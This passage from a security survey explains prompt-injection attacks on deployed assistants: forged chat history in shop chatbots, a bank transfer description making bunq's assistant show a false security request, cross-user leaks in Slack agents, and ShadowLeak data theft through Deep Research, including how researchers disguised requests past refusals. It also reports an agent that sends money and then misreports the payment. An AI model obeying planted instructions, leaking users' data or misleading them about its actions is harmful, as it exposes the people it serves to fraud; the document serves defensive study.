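To measure more harmful attacks, the researchers built a replica, a simulated water-bottle shop, and tested it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In three tasks, they tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write computer code (which costs the shop money and has nothing to do with bottles), and use a notification tool to post a malicious link in a company-wide Slack channel.

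The researchers put the attacker's instructions in a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary user message. If a plugin keeps the roles apart, an attacker can send only ordinary user messages. The researchers also varied how strictly the system prompt limited the chatbot. The table gives average success rates for the five OpenAI models, the only ones in the test that accept extra system messages during a conversation. Each figure covers 50 attempts.

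| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Restricted to its role | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Write code | Basic | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Write code | Restricted to its role | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Write code | Coding expressly banned | 24% | 0% | 0% |
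| Misuse the tool | Basic | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Misuse the tool | Restricted to its role | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Misuse the tool | Coding expressly banned | 60% | 36% | 2% |

For these models, keeping the roles separate stopped nearly every attack. Stricter system prompts reduced unwanted coding but did not protect the tool, and attacks with forged system messages succeeded more often. A shop owner who tightened the chatbot's instructions might therefore have overestimated its security.

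The results for other companies' models are less encouraging. All three of Google's Gemini models misused the tool every time the attacker's instructions came in an ordinary message. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never misused it after an ordinary message but always did after a forged assistant message. Role separation is worth having, but its effect depends on the model. The team tested models from 2024 and 2025 with simple attacks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about newer models or more persistent attackers.

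### Customer reviews that reach the chatbot

Most of the plugins can also copy text from the shop's website so that the chatbot can answer questions about products. Fifteen of the 17 did this without distinguishing the shop's descriptions from customers' reviews. This allows indirect injection, because an outsider could put instructions in a review and the chatbot would read them when another customer asked about the product.

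Kaya and colleagues examined 100 real online shops without planting anything on them. All the shops had working chatbots that used the most popular plugin, and 36 displayed reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. This shows that outside text reached the model at 13 percent of the shops, but not that an attack would have worked there. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 21 percent. The test probably missed some exposed chatbots, because a few refused to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

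A planted review is more likely to work if the plugin passes it to the model under a high-priority role. Providers recommend the tool role, which has the lowest priority, but only one of the 15 plugins used it. Seven passed the copied text as system messages, which gave a stranger's review the same priority as the shop's own instructions.

In the replica, a hostile review contained instructions for the chatbot to search for a rival brand and show the customer the results. With a basic system prompt, the attack worked in about 40 percent of attempts when the plugin added the review to the system prompt, and in 13 percent when it put the review in the tool role. With a stricter prompt, the rates were about 35 and 6 percent. Some of the more capable models did worst when the review was in the system prompt, perhaps because they are better at following the instructions there.

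### The platforms left out of the study

Kaya and colleagues excluded enterprise platforms such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, which they considered more expensive, more complex and generally less prone to these flaws. The study did not test this expectation, though it is reasonable. Eurostar's chatbot had a guard program, signatures and random identifiers, but a visitor could still rewrite the conversation.

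There is some further evidence that chatbots can be vulnerable even at companies that invest in security. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports on a talk by Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a firm that runs bug bounty programmes. De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing AI customer service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 from companies that pay bounties for reports of security flaws. Some chatbots would email a transcript of the conversation without properly checking who had asked for it. De Ceukelaire used this to make a company send a phishing message from its own support address. As with Lena's saved answers, a stranger influenced text that reached another person under the company's name.

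### How the plugin makers responded

The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its own server, where visitors can't edit it. This repair was the most important because that plugin accounted for about half of the affected websites.

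The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but said some customers' set-ups rely on modifying messages. Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but is still open to the attack. The other six plugins still had the flaw when the study went to press. The seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 websites, according to the April 2025 counts. The study identifies plugins only by number, so a shop owner has to ask the supplier whether the server checks the chat history.

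Neither of the two leading makers acted on the warning about customer reviews. Kaya and colleagues built a program that finds the parts of a page where visitors can post, so that a plugin can leave them out. It made one mistake on 30 pages from ten shops and cost about five cents a page to run. They also had a model rewrite the instructions for each tool to forbid misuse, which cut successful attacks by 40 to 75 percent. Nobody has tested either defence against attackers who adapt to it.

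Owners would have had difficulty noticing an attack, because none of the eight plugins showed forged messages in the owner's control panel, and most did not record which reviews the chatbot had read. The researchers found a hint of real misuse in the leading plugin's new templates, which explicitly forbid coding, probably because customers had complained that visitors were using their chatbots for it.

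A shop loses little when someone uses its chatbot for free coding help, but these chatbots were starting to use tools. The leading plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them. Forty-two had tools written by the website's owner, and leaked descriptions suggest these could look up orders, query databases and recover passwords.

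## A bank transfer that reached bunq's assistant

In April 2026 the security firm Blue41 described how a transfer of two cents made the AI assistant of bunq, a Dutch online bank, show a false security request. The instructions to the assistant were in the transfer's description, the short text a payer can add to a payment. Bunq's assistant reads customers' accounts, whereas most of the shop chatbots in the plugin study only answered questions about products. The case is a live demonstration, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the method on bunq's customers.

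### What Finn can see and do

bunq has about 20 million customers in Europe. Its assistant, Finn, began in December 2023 as a replacement for the search function in the bank's app, according to CX Today. Customers still use it that way. bunq (2025) reported that the most common question is how much the customer spent on groceries that month, which Finn can answer only by looking through transactions. Finn also handles about 97 percent of support activity, so customers expect to discuss blocked cards and failed payments with it.

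It is less clear what else Finn could do at the time of the test. *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock*, by Benjamin Kleppe, the bank's machine learning lead, and two Amazon employees, mentions agents for transaction analysis and account operations. *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, a customer story from Anthropic, which supplies the model, describes moving money between a customer's own accounts on request as a future feature. By mid-2026, Kleppe was telling The Stack that Finn could "carry out actions in your name" and see exactly the same data as the customer. An earlier version had left out certain actions for safety.

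All three accounts are promotional, and none lists the actions Finn can take. Finn only wrote text in Blue41's test, so the test shows that a stranger could influence what Finn told a customer, but not that the stranger could have moved the customer's money.

### From the description field to a false request

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a two-step attack. First, the tester sent €0.02 to the target account with instructions in the transfer description. Then the customer asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions. The program running the model fetched the records, including the new transfer, and added them to the model's context. The assistant's answer included what looked like a request from bunq for the customer to confirm their identity again.

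bunq already had guardrails that were supposed to catch injected instructions. According to Vissers and Van hamme, such filters easily recognise a crude attempt, but this text looked too much like ordinary transaction data. Aim Labs had got its EchoLeak email past Microsoft's classifier in a similar way. The shortness of the field didn't help either. Euro transfers allow 140 characters, and a reader who counted the text that Blue41 had published found that it would fit.

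That reader was commenting on Hacker News, a programmers' forum unrelated to the news site The Hacker News. Another reader thought the attack impractical because the victim had to receive money from a stranger, ask about it and then click a link. In *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, tvissers (2026), who had posted the article and is evidently Vissers of Blue41, agreed that it was "not a one-click account takeover". But tvissers pointed out that the customer didn't have to ask about the stranger's transfer, because any question that made the assistant fetch recent transactions could also fetch the stranger's text.

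The number of questions that do that depends on the assistant's design. A grocery total requires only outgoing payments, so a carefully designed program could leave out incoming transfers. Blue41 doesn't report how often the attack worked or whether it worked with other questions.

The bank also knows which account sent the two cents and could freeze that account after the first complaint. This makes the method riskier for a criminal than email, though fraudsters often use accounts opened in other people's names.

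### Why a customer might believe it

A phishing message usually arrives by email or text, and the standard advice is to ignore the link and open the bank's app. Here the false message was inside the app. The customer had logged in to the real bank and asked the real assistant a question, so the usual checks of the sender and the web address would have found nothing wrong. Vissers and Van hamme add that the assistant can mention the customer's real transactions, which the sender of a mass phishing email can't do.

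bunq once gave its customers a reason to trust the app in exactly this way. "Because our app has maximum security, criminals choose to deceive you", it wrote in a message quoted by Silicon Canals in about 2024. That reasoning holds only if the deception takes place somewhere else.

This attack can do harm just by getting Finn to display a request, because the customer may respond by handing over a password or login code. A safeguard that looks for account details leaving the bank would miss the attack, since Finn's answer contains none. The attack is also possible with a read-only assistant, which a bank might consider safe because it can't change anything.

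Customers who give their details to a fraudster can have trouble getting help. In *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2026), the Dutch financial regulator AFM fined bunq €170,000 for replying late to complaints from victims of online fraud. Nieuws.nl's *Bunq beboet door AFM om late reactie op fraude* (2026) reports that fraudsters had persuaded seven customers to share personal data, and that bunq took more than 15 working days to reply properly to each. The complaints date from 2023 and 2024, and nothing connects them with Finn.

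Researchers had demonstrated phishing through a trusted assistant before. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a live demonstration on Gemini, Google's assistant for office customers. An email contained instructions in white text on a white background, and when the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that appeared to come from Google. Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reported that Google also said nobody had used the trick in real attacks.

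The instructions in the Gemini email were hidden from the recipient, whereas a transfer's description normally appears in the customer's transaction list, where a suspicious customer could find it. But people ask for an overview because they don't want to read the list.

### What bunq changed, and who confirms it

Blue41 says it discussed several remedies with bunq: giving the assistant fewer untrusted fields, separating data clearly from instructions, restricting links to outside sites, and monitoring for unusual answers. The two companies then checked together that bunq's measures "effectively resolved the vulnerability". Blue41 doesn't say which measures bunq used, which Willison complained about on the forum.

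The protection depends on which fixes bunq chose. If the transfer description no longer enters Finn's context, a stranger can't use it to steer the answer. If bunq only restricted links, Finn might still repeat a false claim but couldn't send the customer to the attacker's page. Monitoring may detect an attack only after the customer has seen the message. It is also unclear whether the retest used new wording or repeated the original attack.

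No independent second source appears to confirm any of this. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, and its case study ends with an invitation to book a meeting. bunq doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the test. It promised to make money management "smarter and safer" when it announced an upgraded Finn in December 2025, four months before Blue41 published.

The basic claim is still credible. Blue41 named a client that could easily have contradicted it, and the attack follows a pattern others have demonstrated on similar products. The claim that the repair worked is weaker, because its only source is Blue41, which was paid to help or at least hoped to win customers from the story.

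bunq's name has since disappeared from the case study. On 11 June, a day after the forum discussion began, readers noticed that the article's address now led to Blue41's home page. Blue41 later had nearly the same text at a new address, with "a leading European bank" in place of bunq. A caption there gives the amount as €0.01, while the text still has €0.02. Neither company seems to have explained the change. bunq may have objected to the publicity, but the new version makes the same technical claims, so it is not a retraction.

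### The same weakness at other banks

A payment reference is easy to mistake for the bank's own data because the bank stores and lists it with the date and amount, even though the payer writes it. Vissers and Van hamme note that a banking assistant may also read merchant details, support messages and uploaded documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents in commerce, also covers transaction memos on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. It describes injection as especially serious in finance because a payment may be irreversible.

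In the nearest parallel on a real product, Positive Security got the business bank's assistant to produce answers that ran as web code. In one version, the researchers split their text between the references of two one-cent transfers. Euro payments restrict which characters a reference may contain, which normally keeps web code out. But the model could interpret the permitted text and produce the forbidden characters itself, so checking the payment alone wasn't enough. The customer's question helped the attack, so this is weaker evidence of what a reference can do alone than Blue41's test, but the possible damage was greater.

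That bank also advertised AI agents that continuously analyse transactions. Positive Security pointed out that these agents might have flagged the strange references or followed the instructions in them, but it tested neither possibility.

Demonstrations on replica systems suggest what could happen if a banking assistant can make payments. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a user asked a simulated bank's assistant for the total spending in one month, a question much like the one bunq's customers ask most. The assistant fetched 100 transactions, followed instructions in one transaction's note, and sent $50 to the attacker's account. It then told the user that a payment for a music subscription had gone through. The paper's proposed defence, AgentSandbox, stopped the attack in a second example. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack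 or the defence would succeed.

*GreyZone* (2026) reported a less harmful result. A simulated customer asked a banking assistant to pay a bill, and a note on the invoice led it to choose the wrong recipient. The assistant then asked the customer to confirm, and the test ended before it submitted any payment. The confirmation step helped, but it came from the system prompt, so it relied on the same model that the note had just misled. A bank can enforce the step more reliably in the program that executes payments, which can also show the payee's name and account number without using the model's wording, though the customer still has to notice that the name is wrong.

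### Reviews and shopping assistants

Product reviews pose a similar problem for shops, as the chatbot plugins showed. Buyers trust reviews partly because other customers wrote them, which is also why the shop can't vouch for what they contain. In 2024, Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* identified reviews as a possible way to influence Amazon's shopping assistant. Tenable planted no reviews because they could have harmed real shoppers, but it got the assistant to recommend Pepsi over Coca-Cola without them.

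In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala, of the security firm F-Secure, tested the idea by building a replica shop and an agent that could buy a coat and had personal details stored in its memory. A review mentioned a discount code on another site. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent went there and submitted the user's name, date of birth and Social Security number. It almost never told the user afterwards. With 100 runs, the true rate for this set-up could be from about 7 to 20 percent.

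Kankaala deliberately used a cheaper model and gave it vague instructions, so the figure is not an estimate for commercial agents. The more useful finding is that blunt commands failed, while a suggestion that fitted the shopping task sometimes worked. The text that misled bunq's assistant also fitted its context, so a filter trained on obvious attacks would probably miss both texts.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports a live case from 2026 in which the firm Rein Security got an unnamed retailer's assistant to run code on the retailer's servers. Rein said the retailer had still not fixed the flaws in July, four months after being told of them. The outside text came from web pages that the assistant fetched to compare products, not from a field that customers fill in, which limits the case's relevance here. No public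 case so far seems to have involved delivery notes, although a support assistant may well read them when it looks up an order.

### Keeping the description away from the model

Blue41 recommends leaving a description out of the context unless the question requires it. Several people in tvissers's forum thread suggested having an ordinary program show the descriptions to the customer without passing them to the model, as Salesforce had intended with Einstein. This would work for an overview of recent transactions, which the customer asked for in Blue41's test, as long as the descriptions also stayed out of the context for later questions.

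It wouldn't work for every question. One reader gave the example of listing grocery purchases, where the description may be the only clue to what a payment was for. An isolated model with no tools could read each description and return only a category from a fixed list, such as "groceries" or "rent". A hostile description might cause the model to choose the wrong category, but couldn't make it write a message to the customer.

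A bank can also block every link in its assistant's answers except those to its own pages, and keep login requests out of the chat. Ordinary code can enforce both rules without the behavioural monitoring that Blue41 sells, though monitoring could still help detect attacks that the rules don't cover.

Customers may soon read their accounts through assistants that the bank doesn't run. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finom lässt Claude und ChatGPT ins Geschäftskonto schauen* (2026) reports that in October the payments company Finom began letting business customers connect their accounts to Claude and ChatGPT. The connection is read-only for now, and Finom plans to add actions that the user has to approve. Through this connection, a stranger's payment reference can reach a model whose answers Finom can't check for false requests or outside links. If the customer has also connected the assistant to a mailbox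 or let it browse the web, it has other ways to send account data out. Finom can still decide which fields it passes to the assistant.

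## Assistants inside Slack

An assistant in a workplace chat takes requests from many people, often in a single thread, so it can't identify an outsider's text as easily as a bank's assistant that serves one customer at a time. Everyone in the thread can also read its answers. It may work through a service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than to a person and often has wider rights than the employee who is asking. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on several such assistants since 2024, but there seem to be no public cases of criminals using such an attack against a real Slack workspace.

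### PromptArmor's finding of 2024

Slack AI answers employees' questions using their company's Slack messages. In 2024 it searched the asker's private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including ones the asker had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how a colleague could exploit this.

The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions there. The victim had saved an API key (a secret code that lets one program log in to another) in a private channel, and later asked Slack AI for it. Slack AI retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instructions. It replied with a false error message and a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server.

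The attacker could not open the private channel and did not need to know what was in it. The victim would have had trouble tracing the attack, because the answer cited only the victim's own channel. In a second test, Slack AI showed a phishing link to someone who had asked for a colleague's messages, and this time cited the attacker's channel. Both tests were live demonstrations of one-click attacks.

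PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient because the information in the first video was in a public channel, which every member can search. PromptArmor's complaint, however, was that a post in a public channel could steer an answer that drew on private channels. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day.

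Slack (2024) said the flaw arose only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what the patch changed. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* notes that the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. This is a modest barrier in a large company, where contractors may have accounts and an attacker could use an employee's stolen login.

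Slack AI began reading uploaded files and connected drives on the day PromptArmor published its report. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that instructions hidden in a document would work too. If so, an outsider without an account could attack if an employee uploaded the document. SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about this and got no answer. *Slack AI Agent Security Risks*, a rating of the product by the security vendor Adversa AI, still lists messages and documents as possible attack routes. The rating relies on PromptArmor's finding, so it is not evidence that the patched product remains vulnerable.

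In 2026, Zenity extracted customer data from Agentforce through Slack's link previews, a risk already known two years earlier. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes a remedy from Johann Rehberger, which is that an app posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

### A month-long test of two company agents

Slack AI answered questions using the access permissions of the person asking. Companies have since added agents that can also act in other systems, sometimes with their own permissions. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Rodney Beede of the company Life360 reports what went wrong with two of these agents. Beede presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, held on 6–9 August 2026 according to AI Village's *Poster Archive*.

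For a month, a red team (testers acting as attackers) tested two agents in production use, an IT and security assistant called Saturday and a developer assistant called DevBot. Agents of this kind connect to email, GitHub, Zoom and internal knowledge systems.

The agents acted through service accounts with too many privileges, rather than with the requester's own permissions. Any employee could therefore use an agent as a confused deputy, getting it to do things the employee wasn't allowed to do, without any hidden instruction. A company can fix this by checking the requester's permissions before each action, or by limiting the service account to what everyone who can reach the agent is allowed to do.

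In threads with several users, the testers made an agent leak Gmail and Zoom data that belonged to other employees. The agent had presumably fetched the data for one person and then used it when answering another. If so, the program has to keep each person's data out of the context it builds for others. Narrowing the service account's permissions would not be enough, because the first request was legitimate.

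GitHub access continued after a user had disconnected the account. This is a software fault unrelated to language models, and the usual fix is to revoke the stored access token. It matters more with an agent because colleagues' requests or planted text may lead the agent to use the leftover access.

Prompt injection also led the agents to misuse their tools and, in doing so, disclose parts of a service account's credentials. A separate program should hold the credentials and add them to requests after they leave the model, so that the agent never receives them and can't reveal them.

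Finally, the testers tricked the agent into posting a complete phishing message in a channel that reached all staff. As in Zenity's Agentforce test, the message came from the company's own software. A fixed rule limiting which channels the agent may post in, or a human check before it posts to everyone, would prevent this.

These are live demonstrations, but the evidence is limited. Beede's abstract gives no success rates and does not name the company that ran the agents. It also describes no fixes, so it is unclear whether the flaws remain.

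### Whose permissions apply in a channel

Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack that Anthropic released on 23 June 2026, is a better-documented example of a shared account. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that anyone in a channel can tag the assistant and give it work. Its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that an assistant directed by several people can't simply borrow one person's permissions, because no one person would always be the right choice. The assistant may also keep working long after the person who asked has logged off. Claude Tag therefore has its own accounts, and an administrator decides what they can reach from each channel.

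As a result, an employee who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow that. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but necessary. Beede lists a very similar arrangement as a failure. Whether a shared account is a flaw therefore depends on how narrow its rights are and whether the administrator knows who can use them.

Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) reviews the design and does not report an attack. The security firm mainly argues that channel membership now controls access to other systems. Anthropic warns in its documentation that anyone can join a public channel in most workspaces, so nearly everybody can get the rights attached to one. Tenable raised its concerns on 30 June. Anthropic explained the design within hours and later passed Tenable's comments on the set-up process to its product team.

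Anthropic also promises that a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone’s private documents", because no personal credentials are involved. But according to Tenable, Claude Tag connects to services such as Google Drive by reusing the login of the administrator who set up the connection. If that is the administrator's everyday account, people in the channel may be able to reach that person's files. Anthropic's promise therefore depends on companies following its advice to connect a dedicated account.

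Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* describes live tests in the firm's own workspace. Claude refused every instruction the testers planted in Slack messages, GitHub issues and documents. The testers also failed to get the contents of a private channel by asking from outside it. When they asked Claude to contact a server that no administrator had approved, the network blocked the request.

Pluto warns that its attempts were not exhaustive and that the customer does not control whether the model refuses planted instructions. The network block is more reliable because it works outside the model. Claude Tag also keeps credentials out of the environment where the agent works, which should prevent the kind of leak Beede found.

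Less reassuringly, any member of a channel could set up a recurring task with one sentence and no approval, and such tasks keep running after their creator leaves the company. The network log that Anthropic gives administrators omits GitHub traffic and many other tool calls, and the connected systems record the service account's name instead of the employee's. A company would have to match several logs with the Slack thread to find out who caused a harmful change.

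### How models confuse one user with another

The leaks between users in Beede's test probably come from how programs pass conversations to models. Chat formats give all users the same role. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program therefore has to put everyone's words into that role, with names attached. The model must work out from the text who is asking and what that person may see.

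The team tested 26 models on this in simulated offices. In one task, a model controlled access to records such as a salary database, which a personnel director was allowed to see but an engineer was not. Some users lied about their authority. A privacy score out of 100 measured how well the model kept secrets, and a utility score measured how well it served people entitled to an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, because it refused many legitimate requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for utility. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance, with 98.1 and 92.9.

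Privacy usually got worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test can make an assistant look safer than it will be in a long Slack thread. Changing how the program labelled the speakers made little difference. The offices and users were artificial, and the scores do not predict how often a real assistant would leak.

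Users can also harm each other without meaning to. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent remembers this and applies it to a request from a colleague who meant the calendar year. In a simulated Slack workspace, one user's reasonable preference changed the result of another user's task in 57 percent of runs. When a second model removed such preferences before the agent stored the conversation, the rate fell to 6 percent. The study used GPT-4o, an old model, and preferences and tasks that were chosen because they were likely to clash, so the drop is more informative than either rate.

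An attacker can do the same thing deliberately. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this cross-user poisoning. One user presents a harmful instruction as a general rule, and the agent later follows it while serving others. The usual defences rank outside text below users' instructions, but here the attacker is also a user. The attack worked on two real agents, Continua and ElizaOS, in the researchers' own Discord server. Continua put a planted link in another user's reminder, after the researchers had got around its safeguards, and ElizaOS sent real cryptocurrency to another user's account. The researchers tested the attack on Slack only in a simulated workspace.

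Claude Tag's memory is the closest parallel on Slack itself. Pluto's testers had Claude save a harmless fact in one public channel, and it later repeated the fact to a different user in another. It also brought up the fact in reply to an open-ended question that had not mentioned it. Facts saved in a private channel stayed there. Claude is designed to share memory across public channels, but when it saved the note, it told the user it was for "this channel". Pluto concludes that a false fact would spread in the same way, which is plausible, although the firm planted only a harmless one.

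### Slack messages that reach other assistants

A message in Slack can also steer an assistant that isn't a member of the channel. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reports research by the security firm SafeBreach on Google's Gemini assistant for Android phones. Gemini can read chat app notifications, and text in them could make it act on the sender's instructions. The report describes a possible attack rather than an actual incident. Securing a company's own Slack agents would not prevent such an attack, because Gemini is part of the employee's phone.

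An agent can also treat another agent's message as an instruction. A poster by Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin in AI Village's archive describes replica demonstrations with two agents that shared a channel such as Slack or email. Planted text made one agent post in the channel, and a test counted as a success only if the other agent then used a tool in an unintended way. This happened in 21 of 26 tests. According to Pluto, Claude Tag ignores requests that other programs post in Slack, which removes the simplest version of the problem, but it may still read such a message while working on a person's request.

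### Checking everyone who can read the answer

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, argues that an assistant should check the access rights of every participant in a conversation. Suppose a director, an engineer and a contractor share a thread. The director may open the salary file and the product plan, the engineer may open the code and the product plan, and the contractor may open only the product plan. An assistant with a broad service account could reveal all three documents to any of them. If it checks only the person asking, the director can ask about salaries and the other two will read the answer. Checking everyone in the thread limits the assistant to the product plan.

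Anthropic said in June 2026 that it planned an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. The check would stop the contractor from asking for salaries but not from reading the director's answer. Administrators can already limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see, which comes closer to the rule in the Microsoft paper. They have to revise the limit whenever someone joins, and Tenable points out that new members can also read a channel's earlier messages.

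An ordinary program can control who sees stored memories, so the model doesn't have to judge who is entitled to them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which an assistant kept several users' entries in one pool and returned one user's entries to another. Giving each user a separate store blocked this leak, as did filtering entries by owner or checking ownership just before the model received them.

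Under the strict rule, the more people a channel has, the less information the assistant can use there. In a channel for all staff, it could use little more than what every employee can already open, so sensitive questions have to go to a private chat. In direct messages, Claude Tag uses the individual's own account, and it would not work for Pluto's tester until the tester had connected one.

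## Agents that read and answer email

Some AI products read a mailbox only when its owner asks them something. Others reply to or forward messages automatically as they arrive. Researchers have used planted emails to get private data out of both kinds, including ChatGPT with a connected mailbox and a copy of a company's customer-service agent. The known cases in which other people's automatic mailers followed instructions in a stranger's text were harmless.

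### Who starts the process

An email that an attacker plants for an assistant of the first kind has no effect until the owner asks a question that makes the assistant fetch it. The owner also sees the answer and may notice something odd.

When an agent handles incoming email by itself, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee to use it. Anyone who knows the address can trigger the agent at any hour, as often as they like. If the agent replies, the attacker learns what worked and can improve the next attempt. No employee is involved who might become suspicious. The agent can usually send email too, which gives the attacker a way to get data out.

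Microsoft (2024) announced agents of this kind for its Copilot Studio platform, giving the example of one that reacts to an email and looks up the sender's details. Until then, the platform's agents started only when a user typed something. In its release plans, Microsoft calls the new type "fully autonomous agents" that can work in the background.

These agents also need someone's permissions. Microsoft warns in a training page that an agent started by an event uses its creator's credentials for everything, so other people may reach data through those credentials. If a sales manager with access to every customer record builds the agent, a stranger's email starts a program with the manager's access. The agent is then a confused deputy unless something outside the model limits what it can do.

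The two kinds can also combine. *Pwn the Enterprise*, an August 2025 post about Zenity's research, describes hundreds of email addresses where incoming messages automatically become tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. In Zenity's demonstration, a developer asked the AI coding tool Cursor to look through such tickets. Cursor followed the instructions in one of them, collected secret keys from the developer's computer and sent them out. An outsider could create the ticket by email, without help, but the attack still depended on the developer's request.

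### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security firm Radware, explains how one email made Deep Research leak data from a connected mailbox.

The researchers sent an innocent-looking email about a company restructuring, with instructions hidden from the recipient. The user later asked Deep Research for a report on the day's emails. The agent read the planted email and a genuine one from the personnel department, then sent an employee's name and address from the genuine email to the researchers' server. The agent sent only those details in the demonstration, but it could also read the rest of the mailbox.

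ShadowLeak counts as a zero-click attack because the victim never had to open the email. The user did have to ask for a report that covered the mailbox, as The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* explains, although Radware (2025) announced that the attack needed no "clicks, prompts or visible signs of compromise".

The attack was hard to develop. Deep Research refused the first, plain requests as malicious. After the researchers disguised the request, the agent still did not readily open an unfamiliar web address, and when it did, it left out the personal data. These barriers worked inconsistently, so repeated attempts helped. ChatGPT also displayed part of its reasoning, which showed the researchers where each attempt had failed. The final version succeeded in every test, though Radware doesn't say how many there were.

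These early refusals show that the model had some resistance to planted instructions. But the researchers could test attacks on an account of their own for as long as they liked, and a criminal could do the same, then send the victim only the version that worked.

### Why the data left from OpenAI's servers

In EchoLeak, the victim's browser sent the data out when it loaded an image. Deep Research instead opened the attacker's web address with its own browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and the request never crossed the employer's network, so a company that filters its staff's web traffic could not have detected or blocked it.

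The attacker also had more choice of where to send the data. ChatGPT restricted the sites it would load images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. Such a limit would be awkward for a research tool, which has to visit unfamiliar websites. It would be more practical to stop the agent from opening new addresses once it has read private mail. The attack worked when both Gmail and web search were enabled, so users who only wanted a report on their mailbox could probably have avoided it by leaving web search off.

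Radware correctly reported that ShadowLeak left no evidence on the customer's network, but OpenAI ran the servers and could have kept records of the requests. Radware also told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because Radware is an outside firm and considers such attacks nearly impossible for customers to detect.

Radware also called ShadowLeak the first leak of sensitive data to take place purely on a provider's servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* describes EchoLeak and Zenity's AgentFlayer, by contrast, as relying on the user's screen. That is true of Zenity's AgentFlayer attack on ChatGPT, in which an image carried data out of a connected Google Drive. But the name also covers Zenity's attack on a customer-service agent, which sent the data out by email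 and didn't involve a user's screen. Zenity published that attack in July 2025, two months before Radware's announcement, so ShadowLeak may have been the first of its kind in ChatGPT but not in general.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September and cited ChatGPT's five million paying business users as a sign of the potential scale. Only people who used Deep Research with a connected source were exposed, and their number is unknown. Radware expected the same attack to work through calendars, shared drives and other connected services, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

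### ZombieAgent and lasting memory

OpenAI responded to this type of attack by stopping ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so that it could no longer attach private data to one. On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around this rule. *ZombieAgent* (Radware, 2026) describes how ChatGPT could still send out data without changing any address, because it could open addresses that a stranger had supplied.

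The new attack worked in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It could reach connected services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's earlier chats and anything else ChatGPT had saved about them. In the basic version, the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and the attack sent the data out before the victim saw an answer.

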